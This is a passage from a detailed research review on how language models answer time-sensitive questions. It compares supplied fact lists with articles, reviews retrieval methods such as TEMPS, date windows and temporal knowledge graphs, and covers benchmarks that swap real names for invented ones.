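This is weak evidence, because models also fail to answer when there is no text to search, as GPT-4 often did with CoTempQA's lists. Chu and colleagues observe that training a model to be a helpful assistant can make it more likely to refuse, so caution may explain some of the missing answers.

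The bigger problem is that the questions in TimeQA and TempReason are about different people and express time differently, so comparing the two datasets mixes the effect of the questions with the effect of the form of the facts. GPT-4 scored 23 points lower on hard TimeQA questions than on easy ones, although both came with the same kind of text, so question difficulty can matter about as much as the form of the facts.

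Chu and colleagues note that every TempReason question they kept would work with either the article or the list, so they could have made a cleaner comparison between the two. However, they report scores only for the lists.

### The same questions with a list and with an article

Li and colleagues rewrote the relevant facts from each TimeQA text as a list in TempReason's style. They checked that the list and the original text both contained the right answer, then asked the same questions with each. They tested text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, on 100 questions of each type and counted a response as correct only if it matched every right answer.

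The table shows the results when the model answered directly and when it used a method that combines extraction with code.

| Questions | Direct, list | Direct, article | With code, list | With code, article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, one answer | 80 | 38 | 84 | 49 |
| Hard, one answer | 58 | 33 | 67 | 41 |
| Easy, several answers | 49 | 1 | 75 | 13 |
| Hard, several answers | 33 | 1 | 56 | 15 |

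On easy questions with one answer, replacing the list with the article lowered the model's score by 42 points. This is much better evidence than TimeBench's because the questions are the same in both conditions, but it comes from only one old model and 100 questions.

Even with the facts listed in the prompt, the model still got 42% of the hard single-answer questions wrong. Asking it for a chain of thought lowered its average score across four prompt arrangements, from 58 to 49 with the list and from 33 to 26 with the article.

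### Code over extracted facts, step by step

The code-based method, which Li and colleagues call TempLogic, gives the language model the job of extraction and leaves the comparison of dates to an ordinary program. To answer "What team did Eric Cantona play for before Manchester United?" from an article, it works like this:

1. A search tool finds passages related to the question. For each sentence it finds, software picks out the three sentences in the article that are closest in meaning, and it throws the rest of the article away. A sentence about Cantona's position on the pitch would go, and ideally the three about Leeds would stay.
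2. The language model reads what is left and writes out a table of clubs with start and end dates. Leeds United gets 1 January to 25 November 1992, and Manchester United gets 26 November 1992 to 11 May 1997. The model also notes that the question refers to "Manchester United" and that the relation is "before".
3. A short Python program, which the researchers wrote in advance, looks up the dates for Manchester United and compares them with those of every other club. Of the clubs that Cantona had left by 26 November 1992, it should return the most recent, which is Leeds.

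The program's published pseudocode collects every earlier club but omits the step of choosing the latest, which the paper's description includes. The pseudocode also stores only one pair of dates per club, so if a player returned to a former club, the dates of the second spell would overwrite those of the first.

Even so, the program avoids mistakes that the model made when it reasoned in words. When reasoning about Cantona, for example, the model claimed that November 1992 came before 1983.

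On 500 TempReason questions of each kind, with the facts already in a list, the method raised the score from 72.6 to 93.8 on time-event questions with one answer, and from 52.6 to 91.6 on event-event questions. Li and colleagues then gave the model the extracted facts and the code but had it work out the result without running the code. It scored 61.2 on the time-event questions, lower than when it answered directly. Since the extracted facts were the same, the gap between 61.2 and 93.8 comes from the model's errors in comparing dates and following the steps. This is hard to reconcile with calling models good factual reasoners, at least for a model of this age.

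The method also makes it easier to see how much extraction lowers the score. The same program compares the dates whether the facts come from a list or an article, but the score on easy questions with one answer fell from 84 with the list to 49 with the article. Nearly all of that drop must come from the first two steps, either because the software discarded a relevant sentence or because the model copied the wrong facts or dates. So this model had trouble with both extraction and comparison.

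A more flexible approach, in which the model writes its own program, scored 83 on easy single-answer questions when given the list, about the same as TempLogic. Given the article, it scored 24, compared with 38 for answering directly, since exact calculation is not much use if the facts going into it are wrong.

### How many facts, and in what order

Another example from Li and colleagues shows how the layout of a list can matter. The prompt lists the economist Richard Tol's employers in this order: Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (1992), the Economic and Social Research Institute (2006 to 2012), the University of Hamburg (2000 to 2006) and the University of Sussex (from 2012). The question is where he worked before the institute.

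GPT-4 correctly answered Hamburg when asked directly. When the prompt also asked for its reasoning, it chose the Vrije Universiteit, whose line comes just above the institute's. We can't tell from one example whether GPT-4 confused the order of the lines with the order of events, but Fatemi and colleagues tested the effect of order on a large scale.

The facts were all artificial, with names such as E69 for entities and R17 for relations, so that models could not answer from memory. Software draws a random network, in which points stand for entities and lines for relations between them. It then assigns start and end years to the relations and writes them out as a list of facts, so models do not have to extract the facts from prose. A typical question is which entity was the R17 of E69 in 1932. There were seven ways of drawing the network, eight types of question and five ways of ordering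 the facts, with ten questions for each combination, for a total of 2,800.

The networks had about 17 entities on average, but the number of facts varied greatly. Each row of the table covers one kind of network.

| Network | Facts, on average | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from Wikidata, with names removed | 25 | 68.8 | 92.0 | 87.5 |
| Star (one central entity) | 34 | 59.5 | 80.3 | 74.3 |
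| Scale-free (a few highly connected entities) | 53 | 58.8 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| Barabási–Albert (new entities favour well-connected ones) | 144 | 48.5 | 63.3 | 62.8 |
| Erdős–Rényi (connections at random) | 316 | 42.3 | 48.8 | 60.5 |
| Stochastic block (entities in clusters) | 368 | 42.0 | 50.8 | 57.8 |
| Complete (every entity connected to every other) | 620 | 34.0 | 40.3 | 52.5 |

Fatemi and colleagues argue that a network's shape matters as well as its size. Their main example is that models did slightly better on scale-free networks than on stars, even though the scale-free networks had far fewer facts. But in their tables, the stars had fewer facts, and the three models scored slightly higher on them on average.

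Averaged over the three models, accuracy falls with each increase in the number of facts in the table, and the number of facts accounts for most of the pattern. Shape may also have some effect, which might explain why the models did about 11 points better on the Wikidata networks than on stars, which were only a little larger.

TempReason's lists average only about five facts, while an article contains many more statements, most of them irrelevant to the question. Some of the difficulty of prose may therefore come from its length, which would make a long list difficult too, rather than from the need to extract facts.

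The type of question also mattered a lot. The models correctly answered 89% to 93% of questions about when a relation started or ended, but 47% to 72% of questions about which entity had a relation in a given year, although a single fact contains the answer to either kind. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the second kind is harder because the model has to check whether the year falls between two dates. When the models had to list all the entities with a relation in chronological order, the best score was 36%.

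The next experiment was about the order of the facts. The "target" is the entity that the relation points to, such as E69 in "the R17 of E69".

| Order of the facts | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.7 | 60.7 | 63.0 |
| By start time, then relation | 47.7 | 60.5 | 64.6 |
| By start time, then target | 49.1 | 61.6 | 65.2 |
| By relation, then start time | 54.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
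| By target, then start time | 55.9 | 73.6 | 75.0 |

Two numbers in the last row are corrections. The paper prints 73.57 for Claude and 62.60 for GPT-4, but each ordering covers the same number of questions, so a model's five scores must average to its overall score. That requires 55.9 for Claude and 73.6 for GPT-4. The paper probably printed GPT-4's 73.57 one column too far to the left.

Sorting the facts by target and then by date raised Gemini's score by 12 points and GPT-4's by almost 13, although it added no information. Row order doesn't affect the answer to a database query, but a language model reads the list as text and has to bring together the relevant facts before it can compare their dates. Most of the questions ask about the entities that had some relation to a particular target. Sorting puts the facts about that target on neighbouring lines, in date order, whereas a random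 order scatters them among tens or hundreds of others.

Fatemi and colleagues attribute the benefit to matching the temporal flow of the task. But sorting the facts by start time first scored hardly better than a random order, so date order seems to help mainly once the relevant facts are already grouped together.

Tan and colleagues shuffled TempReason's lists of facts, so their scores probably understate how well models could do with well-organised lists. The lists contain so few facts, though, that the effect may be small.

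### Prose written from a graph

Researchers can write prose from structured facts so that it should contain the answer, as Wei, Li and colleagues did in *TIME* (2025). The TIME-Wiki part of their benchmark has 13,848 questions.

Their software took dated facts from a November 2024 copy of Wikidata, covering 34 kinds of relation such as employment and family ties. It kept entities with at least three facts and connected them into 1,300 small networks. To build each network, it started from one entity, added the facts about two or three of the entities mentioned in that entity's facts, and then did the same again. For each connecting entity, the software sorted the facts by date into a timeline. The questions and answers come from these timelines. A language model then turned each timeline into a short story, and DeepSeek-V3 merged the stories of three connected entities into one passage.

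The rewriting can introduce mistakes. When people checked a sample from the whole benchmark, which also covers news and conversations, the original data matched the corrected version about 89% of the time. Wei and colleagues tested the strongest models on the checked questions, a smaller set called TIME-Lite. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

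| Task (TIME-Lite, Wikidata part) | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out times mentioned in the passage | 93.3 | 98.9 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Give the time of an event | 84.5 | 83.2 | 77.6 | 80.8 |
| Decide which of two events came first | 83.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Name what was true at a given time | 75.7 | 80.7 | 78.2 | 82.2 |
| Find an event by its place in a sequence, such as a second job | 39.8 | 45.8 | 57.1 | 52.6 |
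| Find events that overlapped | 46.6 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 54.3 |
| Put a series of events in order | 10.0 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

These models found dates in prose quite well but did badly on tasks that combine many dates. This seems to be the reverse of what TimeBench suggested, but extraction errors add up. One of the paper's examples asks for eight events in order. If a model gets each event's date right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all eight right only about 17% of the time. This is only a rough guide because ordering events doesn't require exact dates, but a low score on the ordering task could come from faulty extraction, faulty sorting or both.

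Wei and colleagues had the means to separate these, since a timeline lies behind every passage. Their results cover only the passages.

Each task in the smaller set has only about 30 questions, so one question is worth about three points. Results on the full TIME-Wiki set are more reliable, and they include Qwen2.5-14B and a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The reasoning version was much better at deciding which of two events came first (93.0 against 82.8) and which lasted longer (81.2 against 63.5). It was worse at picking out times (67.7 against 71.0) and at giving the time of an event (66.3 against 74.5).

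So more reasoning helped the models compare dates but not find them. Wei and colleagues think reasoning models that find the wrong fact early may repeat the same reasoning instead of correcting the mistake.

They also found that models that were good at finding times tended to be good at nearly everything else, and took this as a sign that the harder tasks depend on finding times. That may be true, but strong models tend to do better than weak ones on most tasks, which would produce the same correlation.

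### Having the model write a timeline first

Researchers can also have the model restructure the facts as part of its answer, instead of changing the prompt. *Learning to Reason Over Time* (Bazaga, Blloshmi and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, called TISER. The model first writes out some reasoning, then lists the relevant events in date order, checks its reasoning against that timeline, revises it if necessary, and answers.

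In one example, Scott Smith and Olivia Harrison were married from 1968 to 1980, and Smith died in 1980. The question is whether they were still married when he died, and the correct answer is that they were. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, answered "false" when asked directly. With an ordinary chain of thought, it compared only the start dates of the two events and again answered "false".

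With TISER, the model first noted that the marriage had ended in the year Smith died and concluded that it was over by the time he died. After writing the timeline and reviewing its reasoning, the model decided that Smith was still married when he died. This is right, but the dates alone don't establish it, since both events fall in 1980. The model needed to infer that his death probably ended the marriage.

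The prompt alone brought modest gains. Averaged over five test sets from three benchmarks, GPT-4o's exact match rose from 78.5 to 81.8 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 52.3 to 55.3. Some scores fell, including Mistral-7B's on the hard TimeQA questions, which dropped from 37.0 to 22.1, perhaps because the model had not been trained to work in this format.

Training made a much bigger difference. Bazaga and colleagues had GPT-4o write reasoning, timelines and checks for the training questions, kept only those that led to the right answer, and fine-tuned the small models on them. Qwen2.5-7B then averaged 91.1, compared with 55.4 after fine-tuning on ordinary answers. The training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with their style. But the model's score also rose from 18.0 to 68.5 on Test of Time, which was not in the training data.

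Putting the facts in order on a timeline seems to help about as much as the method's reasoning and checking steps, or less. The full method scored 91.5 on TempReason's event-event questions. Removing the timeline lowered the score to 84.2, a drop similar to those from removing the initial reasoning (84.7) or the check (83.6). On the hard TimeQA questions, removing the check lowered the score by 15 points, and removing the timeline lowered it by 9.

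### When a model extracts the facts for another model

In most of these experiments, the lists came from a database or from experimenters who knew the answer. *When Silence Is Golden* tests structure that software produces from the text. It uses TimeQA, including questions whose correct response is "No Answer". The researchers had GPT-4o-mini cut each text down to the facts relevant to the time in the question. They also had a language model turn the text into a graph of facts, and software chose the facts most similar to the question and rewrote them as sentences.

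The table gives exact-match scores, with the best of the three versions of the graph.

| Input | GPT-3.5, easy | GPT-3.5, hard | GPT-4o, easy | GPT-4o, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 | 4.9 | 21.6 | 20.7 |
| Full text | 30.2 | 21.1 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Text filtered by time | 31.4 | 18.5 | 45.2 | 34.1 |
| Facts from the graph | 20.1 | 15.5 | 30.1 | 26.3 |

Removing irrelevant material from the text raised GPT-4o's score by four or five points, but the model still got more than half of the easy questions wrong. The same filtering made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 on easy questions and slightly lowered its score on hard ones.

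Both models did worse with the graph facts than with the full text. The lists were reliable, but a model extracted the graph facts and could miss some, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. The answering model can't recover a fact missed in extraction, but it might find that fact in the full text. Splitting the text into chunks before extraction lowered GPT-4o's scores further, and the researchers think this is because it broke up passages that belonged together.

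The format may have contributed too, because each fact in the graph has only one slot for a time. One of the paper's questions is who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967. The correct response is that there is no answer, and a model can determine that only if it has the start and end dates of each marriage.

The questions without answers also make the scores harder to interpret. About 12% of the easy training questions have no answer, and if the test set is similar, a model with poor information can gain points by declining to answer.

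Comparing scores from different papers is risky, even for the same model on nominally the same test. Bazaga and colleagues report an exact match of 83.6 for GPT-4o on the easy TimeQA questions with an ordinary prompt, while *When Silence Is Golden* reports 40.0 with the full text. The most likely reasons are differences in how the researchers prepared the texts, chose the questions and worded the instructions. This 44-point gap is about as large as the one Li and colleagues found between facts supplied as a list and as an article, so only comparisons within a single study can show how much the form of the facts matters.

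## Experiments with retrieved passages

In the experiments described so far, the text or facts shown to the model were chosen in advance. In the retrieval setting, a search system selects them, and its selections can be poor. The scores below are raw accuracy or measures of search quality, because none of these studies limits its questions to facts the model already knew.

### From a question to five passages

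The system that Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar (2026) describe in *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* is small enough to run on a laptop, and its basic steps are typical:

1. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into passages, converts each passage into a vector and stores a date with it.
2. The software converts the question into a vector too, and collects the 80 passages whose vectors are closest.
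3. A slower model reads the question together with each candidate and scores the pair again.
4. The five best passages go to a reader, usually a language model, which answers the question from them.

The collection may not contain the fact. One test question is who was president of Brazil in 2016, and the collection has no passage about that year's president, so no search could find the answer there.

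Even if the store has the fact, the search may rank a passage about the right person or office in the wrong year above the correct one. Some questions also need several facts. To say who was the first to visit France after a certain diplomat, a system needs the date of the diplomat's visit and at least the next visit after it. Passages that aren't needed fill the remaining space and can distract the model reading them. The model can also have the same trouble extracting facts as it does with any article, and the passages may contradict what it learned in training.

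### Why similarity search confuses "in 2016" with "now"

Suppose a store contains these three sentences:

- Dilma Rousseff began her second term as president of Brazil in January 2015.
- Michel Temer became president of Brazil in August 2016.
- Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to the presidency of Brazil in January 2023.

Suppose one user asks "Who was president of Brazil in 2016?" and another asks "Who is president of Brazil now?" Both questions and all three sentences are mostly about Brazil and its presidency, so ranking by similarity would probably put the sentences in much the same order for both users.

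Matching on 2016 favours the sentence about Temer, but Rousseff was president for the first part of that year, and her sentence doesn't mention 2016. None of the sentences match the word "now". Lula's sentence answers the second question only because nobody has succeeded him, and a search system can't determine that by comparing the question with one sentence at a time. It needs today's date and a way to identify the latest sentence.

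The scores are just as close together in a real search log from *Let the Agent Search* (Lv, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which a model searches a store of dated events to find who praised the United Arab Emirates in the same month as Iran did. The top ten results date from 2007 to 2014, and their similarity scores all fall between 0.876 and 0.901. The event it needs, Iran's praise of the Emirates in April 2009, ranks first, but scores only 0.007 higher than a 2007 event in which the Emirates praised Iran.

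Language models can also mistake questions about the past for questions about the present. Agarwal and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to label training questions for a small classifier that would separate the two. Among questions that named a year from 2015 to 2021, it labelled between 17% and 63% as being about the present, depending on the year. They had to add a rule that any question naming 2024 or an earlier year is about the past.

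### TEMPO: answers that got worse with retrieval

In *TEMPO*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) collected 1,730 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The questions average about 300 words and cover 13 subjects, from Bitcoin to genealogy, though 801 are about history. Many ask how something developed or changed, so a good answer may need evidence from two periods.

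Annotators gathered useful passages from pages linked in the answers and from pages that Google's Gemini suggested. They also gathered decoys, passages on the same topic that don't cover the time the question needs. The search systems had to find the useful passages in collections of about 10,000 to 356,000 documents per subject.

The twelve retrieval systems performed poorly. They were scored on NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when useful passages appear near the top of the first ten results. The best system, DiVeR, scored 32.0, and BM25, a standard keyword search, scored 10.8. Removing phrases such as "since 2017" from the questions lowered DiVeR's score only to 29.9, which suggests that DiVeR matched topics much more than times. However, a 300-word question often implies its period in other ways.

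Llama-3-70B (2024) then answered the questions with no passages, with passages from three of the twelve systems, or with the passages annotators had judged useful (oracle context). GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100. The last two columns describe the top ten search results, which were also judged by a language model.

| Passages in the prompt | Answer score | Share of needed periods covered | Share of passages relevant to the right time |
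|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | | |
| BM25 | 73.8 | 32.8 | 11.1 |
| BGE (similarity search) | 74.8 | 66.1 | 34.0 |
| DiVeR | 75.6 | 71.4 | 41.3 |
| Oracle context | 80.5 | | |

All three search systems made the answers worse on average. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that passages covering only some of the needed periods mislead the model, but they don't test this hypothesis.

The paper's own results partly support this claim. Answer scores rose with coverage, but BM25, with less than half of DiVeR's coverage, scored only 1.8 points lower. Extending a straight line through those two systems' results to full coverage gives an answer score of about 77, which is no better than using no passages and well below the oracle's 80.5.

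Applying the same rough calculation to the last column gives about 79 if every passage were relevant. Irrelevant text may therefore explain at least as much of the damage as missing periods do. Three systems are too few to separate the two effects, because the ones with better coverage also returned fewer irrelevant passages. A direct test would be to remove everything about one period from the oracle passages and check whether the answers become worse than with no passages.

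The instructions may also have affected the results. The prompt with passages included an instruction to answer "based on the provided context documents", so Llama may have left out facts it could recall.

GPT-4o's scoring is another reason for caution. It graded each response in steps of ten points by how much of the reference answer's content the response addressed, and its instructions included no deduction for false statements. A long, general answer from memory could therefore score well. The questions had also been public on Stack Exchange, so Llama may have seen some of them in training, which would raise its score when it answered without passages.

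The averages count each subject equally, so the ten questions about the cryptocurrency IOTA matter as much as the 801 about history. If every question counts equally, DiVeR's deficit shrinks from 1.7 points to 1.1. DiVeR scored higher than no passages on the history of science and mathematics, 70.9 to 69.5. The oracle context was better than no passages in all 13 subjects, but by only 1.8 to 4.8 points, so even an ideal search would have helped this model little on these questions. On TDBench's two-step questions, Kim and colleagues also found that retrieval lowered some models' scores, but it raised others' by eight points or more.

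### TEMPS: a separate score for time

One remedy is to score time separately from topic. Hassani, Romero and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEMPS* that ordinary similarity is symmetric, so a day matches the year that contains it as well as the year matches the day. They want a passage about all of 2020 to match a question about one day in that year, but not a passage about one day to match a question about the whole year, because it gives little information about the other days.

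They treat each time expression as a bell curve on the calendar. If it runs from day $a$ to day $b$, the centre and variance of the curve are

$$\mu=\frac{a+b+1}{2},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{(b-a+1)^2}{12}$$

so a year has a wide curve and a single day a very narrow one. The mismatch between the question's time (1) and the passage's time (2) is a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

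$$D=\ln\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}+\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+\sigma_1^2}{2\sigma_2^2}-\frac12$$

The similarity in time is $1/(1+D)$. For a question about 15 June 2016, a passage about 2016 scores about 0.16 and a passage about 2019 scores about 0.016. For a question about 2016, a passage about 15 June 2016 scores about 0.00001.

That last number shows a drawback of the approach. "Michel Temer became president in August 2016" dates an event to one month and is the kind of sentence someone asking about 2016 needs, but the formula scores it as a poor match.

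Hassani and colleagues used the formula instead of human labellers to label about 60 million pairs of time expressions, and trained a small model to rank texts in the same way. They then mixed its score with the topic score of an existing search model, choosing the weight given to time separately for each benchmark.

The experiments used four retrieval models. On TimeQA, Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions after reading the top five retrieved passages. The TempReason experiments measured only retrieval performance.

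| Search model | TimeQA, exact match: topic only | TimeQA: with TEMPS | TempReason, needed passages in the top five: topic only | TempReason: with TEMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 21.6 | 37.2 | 79.4 | 77.3 |
| E5 | 29.2 | 38.5 | 85.9 | 78.0 |
| BGE | 26.5 | 37.5 | 84.1 | 77.8 |
| Mistral | 30.3 | 37.6 | 89.7 | 78.9 |

The retrieval gains on TimeQA are large, and they also lead to more correct answers. But the candidate passages for each question come from a single article, so they differ mainly in the time they cover. Ranking them by time alone, with no topic score, led to 35.2% correct answers, more than any of the four topic-only searches. Searching all of Wikipedia would be much harder for a system that relied so heavily on dates.

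On TempReason, TEMPS ranked the first useful passage slightly higher but pushed other useful passages out of the top five. A language model that reads only five passages would therefore lack evidence more often. It is unknown whether its answers would get worse, because Hassani and colleagues scored answers only on TimeQA.

Replacing the trained model there with SUTime, a much simpler program that recognizes dates by rules, raised the share of needed passages that appeared in the top five for all four search models, reaching 90.6% with Mistral. On TimeQA, the same substitution made the search worse than using topic alone.

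They attribute the difference to the regular wording of TempReason's questions. Results in *IA-RAG* (2026) fit this explanation. A language model sorted questions into five types of temporal reasoning and put all 5,397 of TempReason's time-event questions into one type, but spread the 329 questions of another benchmark, ComplexTR, across all five.

Even so, matching years is not enough. In 48% of the TempReason test questions that name a year, the passage with the answer doesn't mention any year from the period in question. For example, a passage might say that somebody took a job in 2011 when the question is about 2016.

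### Date windows and the dates they depend on

Agarwal and colleagues discarded passages from the wrong time. Their system first decides whether a question is about the present, the past or no particular time. For questions about the past, it keeps passages dated close to the time in the question. A question that gives only a year gets a window of one year on either side, which can grow to four if the system finds no passages, while one that gives an exact date gets about four months. For questions about the present, the system takes the passages that best match the subject and puts the latest first, treating 1 October 2025 as the current date.

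They compared this with plain similarity search, a gradual penalty for distance in time, and a fixed window of two years on either side. The first two tests use questions and short dated passages that software generated from lists of office holders, prize winners and similar facts. The third uses passages from real Wikipedia articles.

| Test | Similarity only | Gradual penalty | Fixed window | Adaptive window |
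|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 generated questions (exact match) | 64.9 | 66.2 | 93.5 | 94.8 |
| 193 generated questions on six subjects (exact match) | 33.2 | 35.8 | 68.4 | 76.2 |
| 500 TimeQA questions (chosen sentence contains the answer) | 26.0 | 23.4 | 27.0 | 29.6 |

On the generated passages, a crude fixed window produced most of the gain. The adaptive system beat it by one question on the first test and by 15 on the second. The adaptive system scored the same on the second test when the researchers fixed its window at two years, so the varying width doesn't explain the 15-question lead.

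The order of the remaining passages is a more likely cause. The adaptive system ranks them mainly by closeness in date, whereas the fixed-window version relies much more on similarity. One of the six subjects is the winners of football's Champions League, for which a window of two years on either side leaves five different winners to choose from.

On TimeQA, the same fixed window made retrieval worse. Software had dated each piece of text by the first date in it. For about 22% of the pieces, this was either the subject's year of birth or, where the software found no date, a placeholder of 1 January 1970. Filtering on those dates removed useful evidence, and the share of answer-bearing passages in the top five fell from 46.8% with similarity alone to 39.2% with the fixed window. The adaptive system, which also checks dates inside the text, reached 48.8%. It answered 13 more of the 500 questions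 correctly than the fixed window did, a difference that could be due to chance.

These experiments don't show whether date windows help a language model, because the reader they use copies out a sentence by rule and has no knowledge. A language model might ignore a passage from the wrong year, or recall the answer without any passage. The reader was also weak, since no version of the system got more than five of the 500 TimeQA answers exactly right. The researchers adjusted some rules after studying failures on the test questions, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

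*Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) notes that two popular benchmarks of dated questions, SituatedQA and RealTimeQA, don't include versions of the same document from different dates. These benchmarks therefore can't test whether a search system picks the right version.

### Searching a store of dated facts

Each generated passage in the last experiment was little more than a fact, with one short statement and one reliable date. A temporal knowledge graph stores only facts, each as a subject, a relation, an object and a date. MultiTQ, a benchmark that uses such a graph, has about 461,000 facts about political events from 2005 to 2015.

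Lv and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a search tool for this store and let it choose its own searches, up to 20 per question. The tool can restrict a search to a range of dates, an entity or a relation, and can sort the results by date. They compared this agent with RTQA, an earlier method that follows a set procedure and splits each question into smaller ones. The table shows the share of questions each set-up answered correctly.

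| Set-up | Correct |
|---|---|
| No search | 10.0 |
| RTQA, similarity search | 76.2 |
| RTQA, full tool | 76.7 |
| Free agent, similarity search | 79.1 |
| Free agent, similarity search with a date range | 81.7 |
| Free agent, similarity search with sorting by date | 81.4 |
| Free agent, full tool | 84.4 |
| Free agent, full tool and three worked examples | 88.7 |

The better tool hardly helped RTQA, but it raised the free agent's score by more than five points. The date functions helped more than restricting the entity or the relation. In the search about the United Arab Emirates, the agent found that Iran's praise dated from April 2009 and then searched only that month. The search returned two facts, one about Iran and one about King Muhammad VI of Morocco, who was the answer.

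The agent could also recover from unhelpful early searches. In about 32% of the harder questions that it answered correctly after more than three rounds, the first useful fact appeared in the second half of the search. A fixed procedure would have had to continue with whatever the early searches returned. However, the agent costs more, takes longer and sometimes gets stuck in loops, and the comparison doesn't control for the number of searches.

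Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TCC-RAG*, rely on the store's organization instead of the model's persistence. For each combination of a relation and an entity, such as visits to Iraq, their system keeps a list of events in date order. (They call these lists "causal", but they mean order in time, not cause and effect.) One of their examples asks who was the first to visit Iraq after the Danish Ministry of Defence and Security did. The system handles such a question in this way:

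1. A language model picks out the entities and the relation, and simple rules pick out words such as "after" and "first".
2. The system looks up the date of the ministry's visit.
3. It goes to that point in the list of visits to Iraq and takes the next entry.
4. A language model reads the few facts that remain and writes the answer.

For this question, similarity search missed the fact about Jack Straw's visit on 6 January 2006, which is worded very differently from the question, and returned two facts about Barack Obama's visit a day or two later.

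TCC-RAG answered 84.7% of MultiTQ questions correctly, compared with 76.5% for RTQA. Nearly all of the gain came from questions that need several steps, where TCC-RAG scored 69.1% and RTQA scored 42.4%. When Zhang and colleagues removed the ordered lists and used similarity search alone, TCC-RAG's score on these questions fell to 12.7%.

With the lists, even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that answered 3.2% of all the questions correctly without help, got 76.2% right. This gain reflects the search more than the model's reasoning, because the software had already done most of the date comparisons.

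The lookup returned something for 84% of questions, and the system got 91.2% of those right. For the rest it used similarity search and got 49.2% right. The second group may contain harder questions, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the search method. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their system with the free agent, which scored higher overall (88.7) but used a different version of DeepSeek.

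When the retrieved item is itself a dated fact, the model doesn't have to extract anything, and software can filter by exact date instead of relying on the wording. An empty search result can also show that the store lacks a fact, which five passages from an encyclopedia can't show. After finding a French plan to meet a certain organization in August 2012, the agent searched the following five weeks, got no results, and could conclude that the store contained no later plan before its cut-off date.

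These benefits depend on the stored facts being correct. According to MultiTQ, the first person to visit France after a man named Stephen Williams was Andreas Lubitz, on 26 December 2015. But Lubitz had died in March 2015, when he crashed the airliner he was flying in the French Alps. The database takes its events from news reports, so the "visit" probably came from an article looking back on the year. The agent found this false record and gave the answer that the benchmark counts as correct.

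A store can also contain more right answers than the benchmark accepts. Lv and colleagues checked the 406 answers from their agent that were marked wrong on the simple questions of a second benchmark, and judged that 371 were correct but missing from the benchmark. For example, when asked who played for Burnley from 1960 to 1968, the agent named Andy Lochhead, whom the store lists with those dates, but the benchmark accepts only Willie Morgan.

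### What a supplied list takes for granted

TempReason's lists supply facts that are already selected, complete and dated, so missing evidence can't explain a wrong answer, as it often could when passages are retrieved. Hassani and colleagues tested four unaided search models on TempReason. The best left about 10% of the needed passages out of its top five results, and the worst left out about 21%.

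A complete list also allows inferences that search results don't. A model with a full list of Brazil's presidents can take the last entry as the current president. If it has five retrieved passages instead, the latest president they mention may have left office years ago, and the passage about the successor may have ranked sixth.

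## Experiments that replace real names and dates with invented ones

To measure the familiarity effect, researchers replace the real people and places in a text with invented ones and compare a model's scores on the two versions. The sentences and the steps needed to answer otherwise stay the same.

One rewritten passage in MemoReason, the benchmark by Tighidet and colleagues, is recognizably Wikipedia's introduction to France. It renames the country "Velanthor", moves its liberation from 1944 to 1938, and says that Tarvien Molquesp formed its present system of government in 1949, rather than Charles de Gaulle in 1958. If the question is how many years passed between the two events, the answer is 14 for France and 11 for Velanthor. In both cases, the model has to find two dates and subtract.

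### Early comparisons with unmatched questions

The real and invented versions have to be equally difficult, and early studies did not ensure this. In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 replace the names and other key terms in 300 Wikipedia passages, then translated the passages into Chinese and back to change the wording. With a language model's help, they wrote 900 questions that each combine two, three or four facts from a passage. For comparison, they took 900 real-world questions from three existing benchmarks.

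GPT-4 answered 69.9% of the real questions from HotpotQA, one of those benchmarks, exactly right, and 53.1% of the invented two-step questions. Tighidet and colleagues object that these scores come from different passages and questions, so a difference in difficulty could explain the whole gap. GPT-4's score on MuSiQue, another of the real benchmarks, supports this objection. It was 57.3%, so two sets of real questions differed by 12.6 points, compared with 16.8 points between HotpotQA and the invented questions.

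Wu and colleagues also ran a smaller, more closely matched comparison, rewriting 300 more HotpotQA passages and using only two-step questions. GPT-4 scored 71.4% on the originals, 65.6% after key terms were replaced and 63.5% after the translation. The total drop of about 8 points is less than half the original gap. The rewritten passages still seem to have come with newly written questions.

*UnSeenTimeQA* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment on questions about time. GPT-4 answered 150 questions of each type from TimeQA, TempReason and MenatQA, a third set of dated questions about real people. It answered with no text, with the relevant article, with an article in which random names replaced the correct answers, and with an article and question in which the main person's name changed too. In the paper's example, Lionel Messi of FC Barcelona becomes Teo Tsiuri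 of "FC Aftermath". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | No text | Real article | Answer replaced | Answer and person replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA, easy | 44 | 74 | 52 | 46 |
| TimeQA, hard | 39 | 71 | 56 | 37 |
| TempReason, time-event | 40 | 66 | 28 | 32 |
| TempReason, event-event | 35 | 69 | 40 | 37 |
| MenatQA, scope | 39 | 80 | 53 | 41 |
| MenatQA, order | 35 | 75 | 57 | 43 |

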